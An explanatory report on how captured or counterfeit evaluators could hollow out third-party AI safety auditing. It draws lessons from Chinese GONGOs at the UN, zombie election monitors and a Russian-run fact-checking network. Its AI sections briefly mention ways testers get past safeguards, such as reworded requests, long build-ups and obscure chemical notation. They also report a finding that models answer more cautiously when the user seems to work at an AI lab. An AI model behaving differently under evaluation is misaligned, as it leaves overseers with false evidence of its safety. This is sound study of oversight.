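# Could captured or counterfeit evaluators hollow out third-party AI safety auditing?

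## What is third-party AI safety auditing, and how could it be hollowed out?

In third-party AI safety auditing, an outside organization checks an AI developer's safety claims and practices. The developers are mostly the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer might claim that a new model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, or that it followed its own safety rules before releasing the model. The outside organization, called a third-party evaluator, tests the model or reviews the company's conduct. Anyone who acts on its findings, such as a customer, insurer or regulator, is called a relying party.

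In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest definition of third-party auditing. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The definition describes an aim, because auditing in this full sense did not yet exist when they wrote, only a growing field of partial assessments. Several of them work for evaluators, so the definition also shows what people in the field want it to become.

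In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to undergo yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits are due to start in January 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). In September, six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor under a voluntary White House accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

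### What outside evaluators do

Evaluators test what models can do and how well the safeguards around them work, and they review how companies manage risk. They have far more experience testing models than reviewing companies.

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. The evaluator writes a set of tasks, gives the model the tools they require, and scores its attempts. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sorts hacking tasks into four grades, from tasks for technical non-experts to tasks for experts, and plots how models released since 2023 have done on each. A separate set tests autonomy with simplified versions of AI research and of a model copying itself onto other computers.

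Getting a model's best performance is the hard part of evaluating it. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look incapable when it is only refusing, so evaluators ask for a version without that training. Even then, the worst thing an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do, as Brundage and colleagues note, so finding nothing proves little.

To test a model's safeguards, the evaluator leaves them on and tries to get past them. The evaluator might reword a refused request, build up to it over a long conversation, or ask about a chemical using an obscure notation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that refusal training often changes a model only shallowly, and that safeguards that stop a direct request may fail against an indirect one.

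In a review of company practices, the evaluator reads risk assessments and test records, sometimes interviews staff, and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. The evaluator is often looking for faults of reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists some common ones, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or citing only favorable data. The Forum concedes that documents describe how a safeguard should work but may reveal little about how it holds up under stress. Reviews of company practices are also the least developed part of the field. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

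Developers also hire outsiders to help with their testing, which can be mistaken for checking it. A biosecurity specialist may help a company design its own tests, or work as extra staff in the busy weeks before a release. The Forum calls this supplementation. The work is useful, but someone who helped write a test is badly placed to judge it afterwards. A company that thanks "external experts" may mean people who checked its testing or people who helped with it.

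### Tests, evaluations and audits

People in the field use these words loosely. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that terms like "AI audit" are so loaded that it is almost impossible to know what anyone means by them.

A developer worried that its model knows too much biology might test it with 200 questions about handling viruses, and the model might score 61%. That score means very little on its own. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is a test and not an evaluation, because an evaluation also involves defining the scope, choosing methods, analyzing the results and reporting them. An evaluator would want to know whether the 200 questions cover the steps where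 people trying to make a weapon actually get stuck, how human experts score on the questions, and whether the model answered as well as it could.

An audit needs criteria to check against, such as the developer's written policy. Suppose that policy requires extra safeguards before the release of any model that scores above expert level. The auditor repeats some or all of the evaluation, confirms that the safeguards exist, finds out who approved the release and on what evidence, and then signs a conclusion on whether the company kept to its policy. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for the narrower act of confirming that one specific claim is true, and an audit in their sense involves both verification and evaluation. Little stops a firm that has only run the evaluation's 200 questions from selling the result as an audit. Krywko's September 2026 article, *Can independent AI auditors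 keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit entails.

It also matters whose staff did the work. In first-party checking, the developer examines its own systems. Its staff know those systems best, but the company wants to ship the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. In their view, an internal audit department does not solve this, since it still belongs to the company. In third-party checking, an outside organization makes the judgment, but it may not be independent. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have assessed each other's systems and are direct competitors. An evaluator is independent to the extent that its income, access and future work do not depend on what it finds.

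### Who the evaluators are

The field is small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that it has a few hundred full-time staff in specialized nonprofits and government institutes, including over 100 technical staff at the AI Security Institute.

One of the nonprofits is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and states that METR takes no payment for this work. METR has also begun reviewing companies' reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development, and it gave METR unpublished material to check the argument with. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not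 adequately support its conclusion. Unusually, METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, which took into account changes it expected Anthropic to make, and added an appendix explaining how the two differed.

Commercial firms test for whatever their clients worry about. Chowdhury described to Fathom an automotive client that feared its in-car AI would distract drivers. No existing benchmark covered this, so her company had to build a test that turned the worry into something code could measure. She says she helps clients define "good" in every engagement. A test built this way fits the product closely, but the client helps write the standard it will then try to meet, and nobody can compare the result with another firm's.

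There are also government institutes, chiefly the British one and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, those tests found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outside testing can do some good even when it isn't part of a formal audit.

### Why readers fall back on outward signs

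If a hospital is thinking of buying an AI system and reads that an outside auditor found the underlying model safe, how would it tell whether the audit was any good?

A hospital relying on an outside evaluation of an AI model can't see most of the evidence, often for good reason, since details of how a model fails could help people misuse it. The hospital usually can't see the contract either, so it doesn't know who set the scope, what the evaluator had to leave out, or how long the work took. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. Some developers mention outside testers without naming them, as Google DeepMind frequently does. The hospital can hardly repeat the work itself, because the same input can produce different outputs, companies alter their models after release, and evaluators keep many of their questions private so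 that nobody can train a model on the answers.

Even the evaluator may not know how good its own work is. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, Krywko writes, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. A test under those conditions could make a model look better than it is without anyone intending it.

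Buyers also can't quickly tell good auditors from bad ones by their track records, because when the risk is a rare catastrophe, careless and careful auditors will both look right for years. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it.

So readers judge the evaluator instead of the audit. They look for a statement of independence, which any evaluator can write in one sentence, and for published methods, which anyone can copy and which show that somebody knows how to do the work but not that anybody did it this time. Accreditation should be stronger evidence, because it means a higher body has formally recognized the evaluator as competent and impartial, but AI safety evaluation has little of it. The Frontier Model Forum describes accreditation as still in its early stages, and Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm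 BABL AI, told Fathom that he feels bad for clients because they "can't really tell who's legitimate". Large companies rely on reputation and choose from a handful of recognized names.

A record of unwelcome findings, such as METR's verdict on Anthropic's argument, is harder to fake than any of these. But a reader has to know the field fairly well to look for such a record, and a new evaluator won't have one.

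### Capture, counterfeiting and hollowing out

A reader who judges an audit by its outward signs will misjudge it when those signs remain but the checking behind them has changed or never existed. The cases below are invented.

A captured evaluator is a real evaluator whose judgments have come to serve the companies it judges, a government, or a funder. For example, a team might get most of its income from one developer. It tests the developer's new model and finds that a patient attacker can get past the safeguards in about an hour. The developer's staff, whom the team has known for years, reply that the finding is accurate but lacks context. The team's contract is due for renewal. In its final report, the team puts the attack in an appendix and calls the remaining risk "manageable" in the summary. Nobody has lied, and the team may well believe its own wording. Brundage and colleagues warn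 of this kind of bias, conscious or not, wherever auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge.

Evaluators can be captured through social ties, without any money involved. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access close to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, similarly said that auditors who enjoy the Friday staff drinks find it hard to criticize people who are by then almost friends. The access that makes a deep audit possible also brings auditors close to the company's staff.

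A counterfeit evaluator looks like an independent evaluator but does not do the checking. For example, an institute might have a sober name, an advisory board, and a methods page copied from a respected nonprofit. For a fee, it sends the developer a questionnaire, pastes the answers into a template, and issues a certificate four days later without anyone there ever running the model. A few hard questions about method should expose such an institute, whereas a captured evaluator would answer them well. Honest but thin work is a separate problem. An evaluator with five days and the same access as any customer may miss a serious flaw without favoring anybody.

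Third-party auditing as a whole is hollowed out when audits continue but readers can no longer learn anything from a passing report. Suppose, for example, that half of all developers are sound, and that honest auditors pass 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. A reader who sees a pass can then be 82% confident that the developer is sound (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.2). If half of the audits instead come from captured or counterfeit evaluators that pass everyone, sound developers pass 95% of the time and unsound ones 60%, and a pass supports only 61% confidence.

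That still assumes that developers are matched with auditors at random. Suppose instead that they can go auditor shopping, choosing or replacing evaluators until one gives the result they want. The unsound developers all go to the evaluators that pass everyone, while the sound ones stay evenly split. A developer that passes now has a 49% chance of being sound, slightly lower than the reader would have assumed without the report. A quarter of the audits are still honest, and almost every developer has a clean report.

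## How have governments built organizations that pass as independent monitors?

Governments faced independent monitors long before AI developers did. Human rights groups report on their prisons and election observers report on their voting, and some governments have responded by organizing monitors of their own. Two cases are well documented: the Chinese organizations that speak as independent groups at the United Nations in Geneva, and the observers, many of them with Russian backing, who praise deeply flawed elections. In both cases, the government wants a favorable verdict that appears independent, and an AI developer might want the same.

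### How a group gains a voice at the UN

The UN Human Rights Council has 47 member states, meets in Geneva at least three times a year, and reviews governments' human rights records. Non-governmental organizations (NGOs) supply it with facts and testimony that governments would often prefer to keep quiet. To speak there, an NGO needs consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). Thousands of organizations have this status. They can't vote, but they get passes to the building and can make oral and written statements, host events, and talk informally with diplomats.

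According to Viana David (2025), in *China's efforts to block civil society access to the United Nations*, a 1996 resolution requires applicants to work on matters within ECOSOC's remit, support the UN Charter, have a democratically adopted constitution, and disclose their funding sources, including any governments. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reports that applicants file their charter, registration certificate and latest accounts, and state in a questionnaire whether government officials sit on their board or executive team and how much money the government gives them.

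UN staff do some basic vetting and pass the file to the Committee on NGOs in New York, a body of 19 member states. Its members from 2023 to 2026 included China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Eritrea, Pakistan and Zimbabwe, as well as the United States, Britain, Chile and Costa Rica. ICIJ found that half of the committee's members over the past ten years were authoritarian regimes by the Economist Intelligence Unit's ratings. So the states that NGOs criticize also decide which NGOs get in. ECOSOC can overrule the committee but usually accepts its recommendations.

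The committee rarely rejects applicants outright. A member that dislikes an applicant asks it a question during the session, which automatically postpones the application to a later session. Viana David counted 747 such questions from China between 2020 and 2024. Some were about money or past activities, and others were about why an article on the applicant's website had called Taiwan a country. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited more than 15 years until ECOSOC overruled the committee. As of April 2025, no organization dedicated to the rights of Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people whom China has detained in large numbers in its Xinjiang region, had obtained the status.

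### Who got in

In 2025, ICIJ and 42 media partners published China Targets, an investigation of how the Chinese state pursues its critics abroad. Human rights advocates had told the reporters that China was flooding Geneva with fake NGOs. Diplomats and activists there call these groups GONGOs, or government-organized non-governmental organizations. The reporters identified 106 groups on the UN's list of accredited organizations with headquarters in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan.

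They then spent months on checks that the UN's procedure leaves out. They read the groups' websites in both Chinese and English, and sometimes found that only the Chinese version mentioned ties to the state. They recovered deleted pages from a web archive, looked up directors in party and government sources, and went through annual reports.

ICIJ classed an organization as a GONGO if the Chinese state provided most of its funding, a serving government or party official held a leading post, or it made pro-China statements at the UN. Fifty-nine of the 106 qualified. At least 46 had leaders with roles in the government or the Communist Party, and ten received more than half of their money from the state.

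Of these criteria, money and jobs are decent evidence of control, but praise for China isn't, because people can admire their government without taking orders from it. Only 28 of the 59 organizations met two or more criteria. At most 56 met the money or jobs criteria (46 plus ten), so at least three seem to be on the list for their statements alone.

ICIJ's count is cautious in one respect. Every Chinese NGO must register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and accept monitoring by a government department or the party, and ICIJ did not count this against any organization. Its criteria also leave out the pledges of loyalty to the party that 53 of the organizations have published, and the arrangements that let the party intervene in decisions at 12 of them, such as who leads the organization.

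Viana David does count such signs, including internal party branches and former officials in leading posts, and concludes that nearly all of the 106 appear to be GONGOs. He works for the International Service for Human Rights, an NGO that trains activists to use the UN and has clashed with Chinese delegates there. The group also supplied the speaking records that ICIJ analyzed, so the two counts are not fully independent. They differ mainly in how much party oversight they allow an organization to have before they stop treating it as independent. Counting only the evidence about leaders still gives 46 of the 106.

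The China Society for Human Rights Studies, the busiest of these groups, does roughly what a real human rights institute does. It has had consultative status since 1998, publishes a bilingual journal, runs symposiums, and holds exhibitions inside the UN building. Three of its top leaders hold positions with the Communist Party, ICIJ reports, and its name appeared more than 300 times on the Council's speakers' lists between 2018 and 2024. A representative told reporters, "We are simply an academic institution." Viana David traced some of its money to a foundation whose constitution lists the party's propaganda department as its supervising authority.

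The number of such groups grew quickly after 2018, when evidence of the Xinjiang detention camps drew international attention. China's foreign ministry said in 2020 that it had "vigorously supported and guided" domestic NGOs to go abroad, and from 2021 local governments offered seminars and online tutorials on applying for consultative status. Viana David calculates that Chinese GONGOs gave five statements at the Council in 2018 and 82 in 2024, about one in 25 of the NGO statements made there. ICIJ reviewed hundreds of statements by Chinese NGOs and found none that criticized China.

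GONGOs also crowd out other NGOs, because speaking time is limited. When the Council adopted the results of its 2024 review of China, NGOs had ten speaking slots, and five went to Chinese organizations that ICIJ had identified as GONGOs. One of their speakers, representing the Beijing Crafts Council and the China Ethnic Minority Association, praised the government's support for handicrafts and its respect for ethnic traditions in places such as Xinjiang.

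### Why the UN's checks did not stop them

Applicants must disclose government ties, so a truthful applicant with a party official as its director would have to report that on the form. But disclosing such ties does not disqualify anyone. Under the 1996 resolution, ICIJ explains, an organization counts as non-governmental if no government or international agreement established it. A group can meet that definition and still take instructions from a government.

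The reporters also had a large advantage over the UN's staff, who mostly see what applicants send them. Applicants can easily produce an English-language charter and a set of accounts, especially with a government tutorial. Most of the revealing evidence was in Chinese, and some of it survived only in web archives.

Some committee members noticed and asked questions. By Viana David's count, the United States put 78 to China-based applicants between 2020 and 2024, and Britain asked groups with ties to ministries how they could remain non-governmental. But questions only delay an application. A group backed by a state can presumably wait, and a quarter of the 106 obtained their status in 2022 and 2023 alone. The same delay may force an independent group with one employee to give up. The committee has therefore failed both to keep out groups that governments run and to admit groups that governments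 dislike.

Nobody at the UN screens a group again once it has been admitted. The UN's human rights office told ICIJ that it could not start separating "authentic" from "non-authentic" NGOs because the distinction was unworkable and open to abuse. The concern about abuse has some merit. Chinese diplomats already describe Uyghur campaigners as separatists whom the UN should keep out of the building, and a power to expel fake NGOs would help them do that. Viana David shares the worry. He advises against any blanket definition of a GONGO and proposes judging case by case whether the state effectively controls a group and whether the group consistently repeats the state's positions and never criticizes it, with both required.

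The Council's experience suggests that who accredits evaluators matters at least as much as the questions on the application form, and that applicants' disclosures do little unless someone has both the authority and the will to act on them.

### Observers whom the government invites

In election observation, the government under scrutiny has even more control. It largely decides which international observers to invite, so very little stops it from auditor shopping.

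In October 2013, President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan won re-election with 85% of the vote. According to *Disgraced*, by the think tank European Stability Initiative (ESI), the country's election commission counted nearly 1,300 international observers from 50 organizations. Forty-nine of the organizations praised the vote as free and fair. The exception was ODIHR, the election office of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), which sends large missions for long periods. Foreign Policy reported that ODIHR found significant problems at every stage of election day and concluded that restrictions on speech, assembly and association had undermined the vote.

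Christopher Walker and Alexander Cooley used that election to introduce the term "zombie monitors" in Foreign Policy, for fake observer groups that praise obviously flawed elections to drown out real criticism. Yet elected politicians from respectable European institutions gave Aliyev some of his most useful praise. Delegations from the European Parliament and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, congratulated Azerbaijan on a "free, fair and transparent electoral process", in the words of PACE's *Presidential election in Azerbaijan*. The Norwegian Helsinki Committee's *Surprise EP and PACE statement on the presidential election in Azerbaijan* pointed out that Azerbaijani observers had found multiple voting.

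Even the OSCE was divided. PACE's own report on the election describes two rival press conferences the day after the vote. ODIHR appeared at one with the delegation of the OSCE's parliamentary assembly. Later that day, the politician who coordinated the OSCE's short-term observers announced that he fully endorsed the other side's conclusions.

In this report's terms, a zombie monitor is a counterfeit evaluator, while a parliamentary delegation that praises a bad election is a real evaluator that may be captured, careless or credulous. Azerbaijan's government benefited from both, and a voter watching television could not easily tell them apart.

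### Counting the zombies

Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, wanted to measure how common low-quality election observers have become. They tried to identify every international group that observed any of 1,067 national elections held between 2000 and 2020, excluding those in long-established rich democracies. They started with the reports of well-known missions, which often list the other observers present, and then searched government websites, news reports and the groups' own publications in several languages. They found 141 organizations.

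They define a low-quality monitor as one that is neither willing nor able to report fraud. Such a group may send a few people for election day only, visit few or no polling stations, and publish its congratulations before the polls close. It often has a serious-sounding name and a retired statesman as its leader. One group in the data, the Central European Group for Political Monitoring, has no physical headquarters.

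The three political scientists could not measure willingness and ability directly, so they used two proxies. Their main measure classifies a group as low-quality if it has not endorsed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, a voluntary code from 2005. By this measure, 107 of the 141 groups are low-quality. Their other measure classifies a group as low-quality if most of its final reports were either never made public or shorter than three pages, which is true of 113 groups. Reports by the established high-quality groups average 43 pages.

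By the main measure, low-quality monitors attended about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. The number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly steady, so by the end of the period the two kinds attended about the same number of elections.

Sunn Bush and colleagues find only limited evidence that less democratic countries host more low-quality monitors. The link appears in the simpler versions of their analysis but fades once they account for things like national income and recent political change. The *Supporting Information for "Zombies Ahead"* adds that partial democracies are the most likely hosts. A plausible reason is that a government holding a partly open election has a doubtful public to convince, while one that allows no opposition may not bother inviting monitors.

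Ties to Russia predict an invitation much better. For an otherwise average country, the model's estimated chance of having at least one low-quality monitor at an election is 42% if the country exports nothing to Russia and 60% if it sends a quarter of its exports there. Countries that share more regional organizations with Russia are also generally more likely to have such monitors. So are countries that belong to regional organizations with mostly authoritarian members, although by the main measure that effect is no longer statistically significant once the model also controls for organizations shared with Russia.

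These are correlations, and countries that trade heavily with Russia differ from others in many ways that a model can't fully capture. But the history fits the pattern. In the early 2000s, ODIHR's observers condemned flawed elections in several post-Soviet states, and mass protests followed. Russia accused the OSCE of double standards and began to promote alternatives. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led regional organization, adopted its own framework for observing elections in 2002. An NGO with a similar name, CIS-EMO, appeared in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod, and its reports have been "virtually identical" to those of the CIS. In 2018, people with ties to the Russian government helped create another group, AFRIC, which later observed elections in Africa.

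Ties to China, by contrast, do not predict low-quality monitors, according to the *Supporting Information for "Zombies Ahead"*. Sunn Bush and colleagues suggest this is because China holds no national elections and so has no critical observers at home to answer. It does face criticism at the Human Rights Council, and its GONGOs went there. Two countries are a small sample, but both concentrated on imitating monitors where real ones had begun to hurt them. If AI developers behaved similarly, counterfeit evaluators would be scarce while audits are voluntary and mild, and would become worth paying for once a bad report could block a release.

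### Can a declaration tell good monitors from bad?

Established observer groups had anticipated this problem. In October 2005, 21 of them launched the Declaration of Principles at the UN in New York. Patrick Merloe of the National Democratic Institute (NDI), a US nonprofit that observes elections, helped negotiate it. In *Statement of Patrick Merloe* (Merloe 2006), he presented it to a US commission as a "clear benchmark" for observers' integrity.

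The Declaration describes honest monitoring well. Under its principles, observers should be free of political and economic conflicts of interest. Missions should not take money or logistical support from the government holding the election, and should disclose their funders on reasonable request. They must be large enough, and stay long enough, to judge the whole process, including the campaign and the count. They should publish a preliminary statement and a final report. A group that observes only one part of an election must say so publicly and draw no conclusion about the rest. AI evaluators with five days and limited access could usefully adopt the same rule.

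Endorsers promise to "use every effort" to comply, and if they depart from the terms, they should explain why in public and answer questions from fellow endorsers. An organization joins by sending a notice to the UN's Electoral Assistance Division, which records it. The text does not provide for inspecting applicants or expelling members.

Joining therefore costs almost nothing, and one might expect it to mean almost nothing. The figures in Sunn Bush and colleagues' study show otherwise. Here is how endorsement compares with their test of whether groups publish proper reports:

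| | Passes the reporting test | Over half of final reports missing or under three pages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the Declaration (34 groups) | 20 | 14 |
| Did not endorse (107 groups) | 8 | 99 |

Groups that have not endorsed the Declaration almost always fail the reporting test, while about 59% of endorsers pass. A missing endorsement is therefore stronger evidence against a group than an endorsement is in its favor. The reporting test is also flawed because it measures openness and length rather than honesty. The Economic Community of West African States, an endorser, says it writes detailed final reports, but its member governments usually do not let it release them.

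Sorting election monitors by whether they endorsed the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* gives some odd-looking results. The 54 endorsers that NDI lists include the League of Arab States, most of whose members are not democracies, as well as PACE and the European Parliament, whose delegations had praised Azerbaijan's 2013 election. *Supporting Information for "Zombies Ahead"* codes the UN's own human rights office, the Nordic Council and NATO as low-quality because they did not endorse it. None of these three is a zombie, and they probably observe elections too rarely to have signed. MEMO 98, an observer group that attended the Declaration's 20th anniversary meeting, says it fully supports the principles although it is not a signatory.

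Although endorsement is easy, it probably works even this well as a signal because few people outside the field rely on it. An organization that exists to please one president has had no reason to write to the UN. If donors or newspapers began to insist on endorsement, zombie monitors could send in their notices the following week, and endorsement would be a much weaker signal. A voluntary code for AI evaluators would have the same weakness if signing it were enough to win contracts.

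The principles now have 54 endorsers, up from 21, according to UN Geneva's *Joint Press Statement on the 20th Anniversary Implementation Meeting* (2025). The endorsers met in Geneva in December 2025 to reaffirm the principles, and NDI (2025) warned on that occasion that election observation was under threat as never before. The joint statement repeats the original commitments but adds no test for new members.

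### Is the line between real and fake too simple?

*Mimicking Democracy Promotion*, published by E-International Relations and written by an Austrian researcher who has observed elections for the OSCE, rejects the division of election observers into impartial professionals and biased amateurs. It compares 16 CIS and OSCE statements on elections in four countries between 2010 and 2023, and draws on 13 interviews with senior practitioners, one of them from the CIS. It argues that the CIS practices a rival form of observation. CIS observers first ask whether an election complied with national law and then whether it met international standards, while the OSCE puts international commitments first.

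He also concedes that Western observers are open to criticism. In Kazakhstan, he and a partner assessed polling stations although neither spoke Kazakh or Russian. The public also doesn't necessarily judge observers as Western researchers do. Sunn Bush and colleagues cite a study in Tunisia in which observers from the Arab League increased an election's credibility more than those from the European Union or the United States.

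Part of this objection is right. Quality comes in degrees, and Sunn Bush and colleagues themselves keep a middle category for groups such as the African Union that fit neither label. The performance of the two parliamentary delegations in Azerbaijan also suggests that established institutions are not always reliable.

The objection is a much weaker defense of the CIS, because its observers put national law first and a government that wants to rig an election can write that law. In his own comparison, the Austrian researcher found that CIS observers were far less likely to raise major shortcomings or fundamental freedoms. When they did mention irregularities, they usually called them technical deficiencies that had not affected the result. He calls the practice mimicry, as when a harmless hoverfly looks like a wasp. Several of his OSCE interviewees said the CIS waits for the OSCE to announce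 its press conference and then schedules its own an hour earlier, which a difference in legal philosophy doesn't seem to explain.

Mochtak et al., in *Bias in the eye of beholder*, compared the OSCE's election reports with outside experts' assessments and found that the two largely agree, and increasingly so over time. Experts may share the OSCE's outlook, so this agreement doesn't prove that the OSCE is neutral. The main bias they found, though, favored Russia and its allies, the opposite of what Russia alleges. Years of Russian pressure didn't cripple the OSCE's work, but Mochtak et al. suggest that it put the organization on the defensive and made its reports milder than the facts warranted.

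How a group responds to bad elections is a better test than any label. The political scientist Judith Kelley, whose earlier data Sunn Bush and colleagues build on, classed monitors as less critical if they criticized highly problematic elections less than half the time. Applying this test requires a record of several elections and someone else's judgment of how bad they were. New groups have no such record, and most of the public will never look for one.

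Governments can benefit from a friendly monitor even if no one fully believes it. Sunn Bush and colleagues cite research finding that competing verdicts make protests after a flawed election less likely. An OSCE observer told the Austrian researcher about a post-communist head of state who met four observer missions after an election in the 2000s. Two friendly NGOs praised the vote, the CIS mentioned some shortcomings but said they had not affected the result, and the OSCE's representative listed serious violations. Television cameras were then let in, and the head of state announced that all the international observers except one were quite satisfied.

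## What did sham fact-checkers copy from real ones, and what could they not copy?

Fact-checkers are journalists who test public claims, such as a minister's unemployment figure, and publish a verdict with their evidence. In 2016 they adopted a voluntary code much like the one for election observers. Full Fact, a British fact-checker that helped design the code, complained in *International Factchecking Network Code of Principles* that partisan groups were describing work as "factchecked" when it was nothing of the kind. Facebook then made signing the code a minimum condition for fact-checkers who wanted to work with the company, which made a signature valuable. In January 2017 the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which runs the code, began vetting applicants, according to the Poynter Institute's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* (2021).

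In April 2025, the Russian state news agency TASS and the Moscow nonprofit ANO Dialog launched the website of the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), which imitates the body that vets fact-checkers. This is more ambitious than imitating a single fact-checker, because a counterfeit accreditor can accredit any number of counterfeit evaluators, and each can truthfully call itself a member of an international network.

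### How the IFCN admits members

The Poynter Institute, a US journalism nonprofit, founded the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) in 2015. The network accepts legally registered organizations that regularly publish nonpartisan fact-checks. Under the IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, an organization can't join if a state, a party or a politician controls its editorial work. An organization may take state money if the assessor finds that the funding is clearly separate from its editorial work. The ban on state-controlled media dates from 2020, according to the IFCN's transparency report for that year.

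The IFCN has 31 criteria for members. An independent organization must name every source of 5% or more of its revenue. Members must also publish a corrections policy and give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. An outside assessor, typically a journalism professor, researcher or media consultant who knows the region, reviews the evidence and recommends approval or rejection. The IFCN's advisory board then votes, and approval requires at least six votes. Poynter (2018) said that it publishes the application and the assessor's recommendation, so outsiders can see why a member passed.

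According to an older version of the IFCN's application page, the applicant pays the network $200 and the network pays the assessor $350. The assessor earns nothing extra for a favorable verdict. But $350 doesn't buy much of an expert's time, and a rejected applicant can apply again as often as it likes, with a different assessor each time. If an unsuitable applicant has a one in five chance of getting past any given assessor, five attempts, costing $1,000, give it a 67% chance of at least one recommendation. The board could still refuse, but many of its members run fact-checking organizations themselves and abstain only when the vote concerns their own.

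Members reapply every year under nearly the same requirements as newcomers, and the board can remove a member that breaks the code between renewals. Reviewing applications is slow. Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checking site, reported that the IFCN had temporarily stopped taking new applications to work through its backlog. In 2024 the network reviewed 226 applications and certified 116, according to *As threats grow fact checkers double down on standards IFCN report finds*. Some of the others may have been unfinished, so these figures don't give a pass rate. The list then had 182 organizations in 57 countries.

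Europe has a second network with a similar procedure, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN). More than 40 organizations approved its code in September 2022, according to Full Fact's *International networks*. The EFCSN also uses outside assessors for both new applications and renewals. Its code is open to organizations that focus on Russia or Belarus, so being Russian doesn't prevent an organization from applying.

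IFCN membership matters mainly because large companies have looked for it. According to the IFCN's *Signatory Benefits*, Meta, Google and TikTok have made it a condition of some programs, although usually not the only one. Anyone can paste the IFCN's badge onto a website, but platforms can check the public list of signatories, and the IFCN warns that an organization displaying the badge is not a signatory unless it is on that list. This protection depends on platforms continuing to care about membership. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, and Watt and Riedlinger (2026), in *The collapse of trust in facts*, describe the whole fact-checking movement as in retreat.

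### What GFCN's founders wanted

TASS's *Russia-led fact-checking association launches platform to fight fake news* reports that Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called GFCN a response to Western disinformation and "biased pseudo-fact-checking activities". In the preamble to GFCN's *Code of responsible fact-checking* (2024), the founders argue more soberly that governments and technology companies are setting rules for verification without international consensus, which invites bias, and that opaque algorithms make the problem worse.

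This complaint has some basis. Some of the world's largest platforms did rely on a list that one American institute keeps, and established fact-checkers do vote on who may join them. Critics in democracies also accuse fact-checkers of bias. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, acknowledged this criticism at its conference in June 2026 but insisted that fact-checkers had made every effort to be fair.

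A rival network could help with this if it let outsiders test its members for bias. When GFCN's founders announced their network at a Moscow forum in November 2024, Vladimir Tabak, the head of ANO Dialog, instead wanted to unite fact-checkers "around those who share our views and values", and he ruled out working with existing networks. EDMO, a European observatory that studies disinformation, quotes him in *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*. Moscow's city government set up ANO Dialog in 2019, and both the European Union and the United States have sanctioned it over disinformation.

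### Two codes compared

The networks' names differ by one word and their initials by one letter. Their written rules compare as follows:

| | IFCN | GFCN |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Registered organizations that regularly publish fact-checks | Individuals or organizations that sign the code, take training and pass a check |
| State control | Disqualifies an applicant | No rule |
| Funding | Independent members name each source of 5% or more | No disclosure rule |
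| Who checks members | Outside assessors, then a board vote | GFCN, at random |
| Sources | Enough detail for readers to repeat the check | Members share their methods and sources |
| Corrections | Published policy, and readers can complain to the IFCN | Members fix errors, with GFCN bodies involved in a "control check" |

The two codes are most alike on sources and corrections, where a promise is enough. They differ where outsiders would be able to inspect something, such as an organization's accounts or who controls it. A state news agency founded GFCN, so the network could hardly have adopted a rule against state control. If two GFCN members disagree or have a conflict of interest, the network's own management helps form the committee that settles it.

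The drafting also looks hurried. The tenth principle, on cooperation with others, begins by repeating the second principle's entire paragraph on human rights word for word. *On the Code of Responsible Fact-Checking*, from the Russian Embassy in Nepal, invited people to join by emailing a description of their experience "in free form" to a Dialog address.

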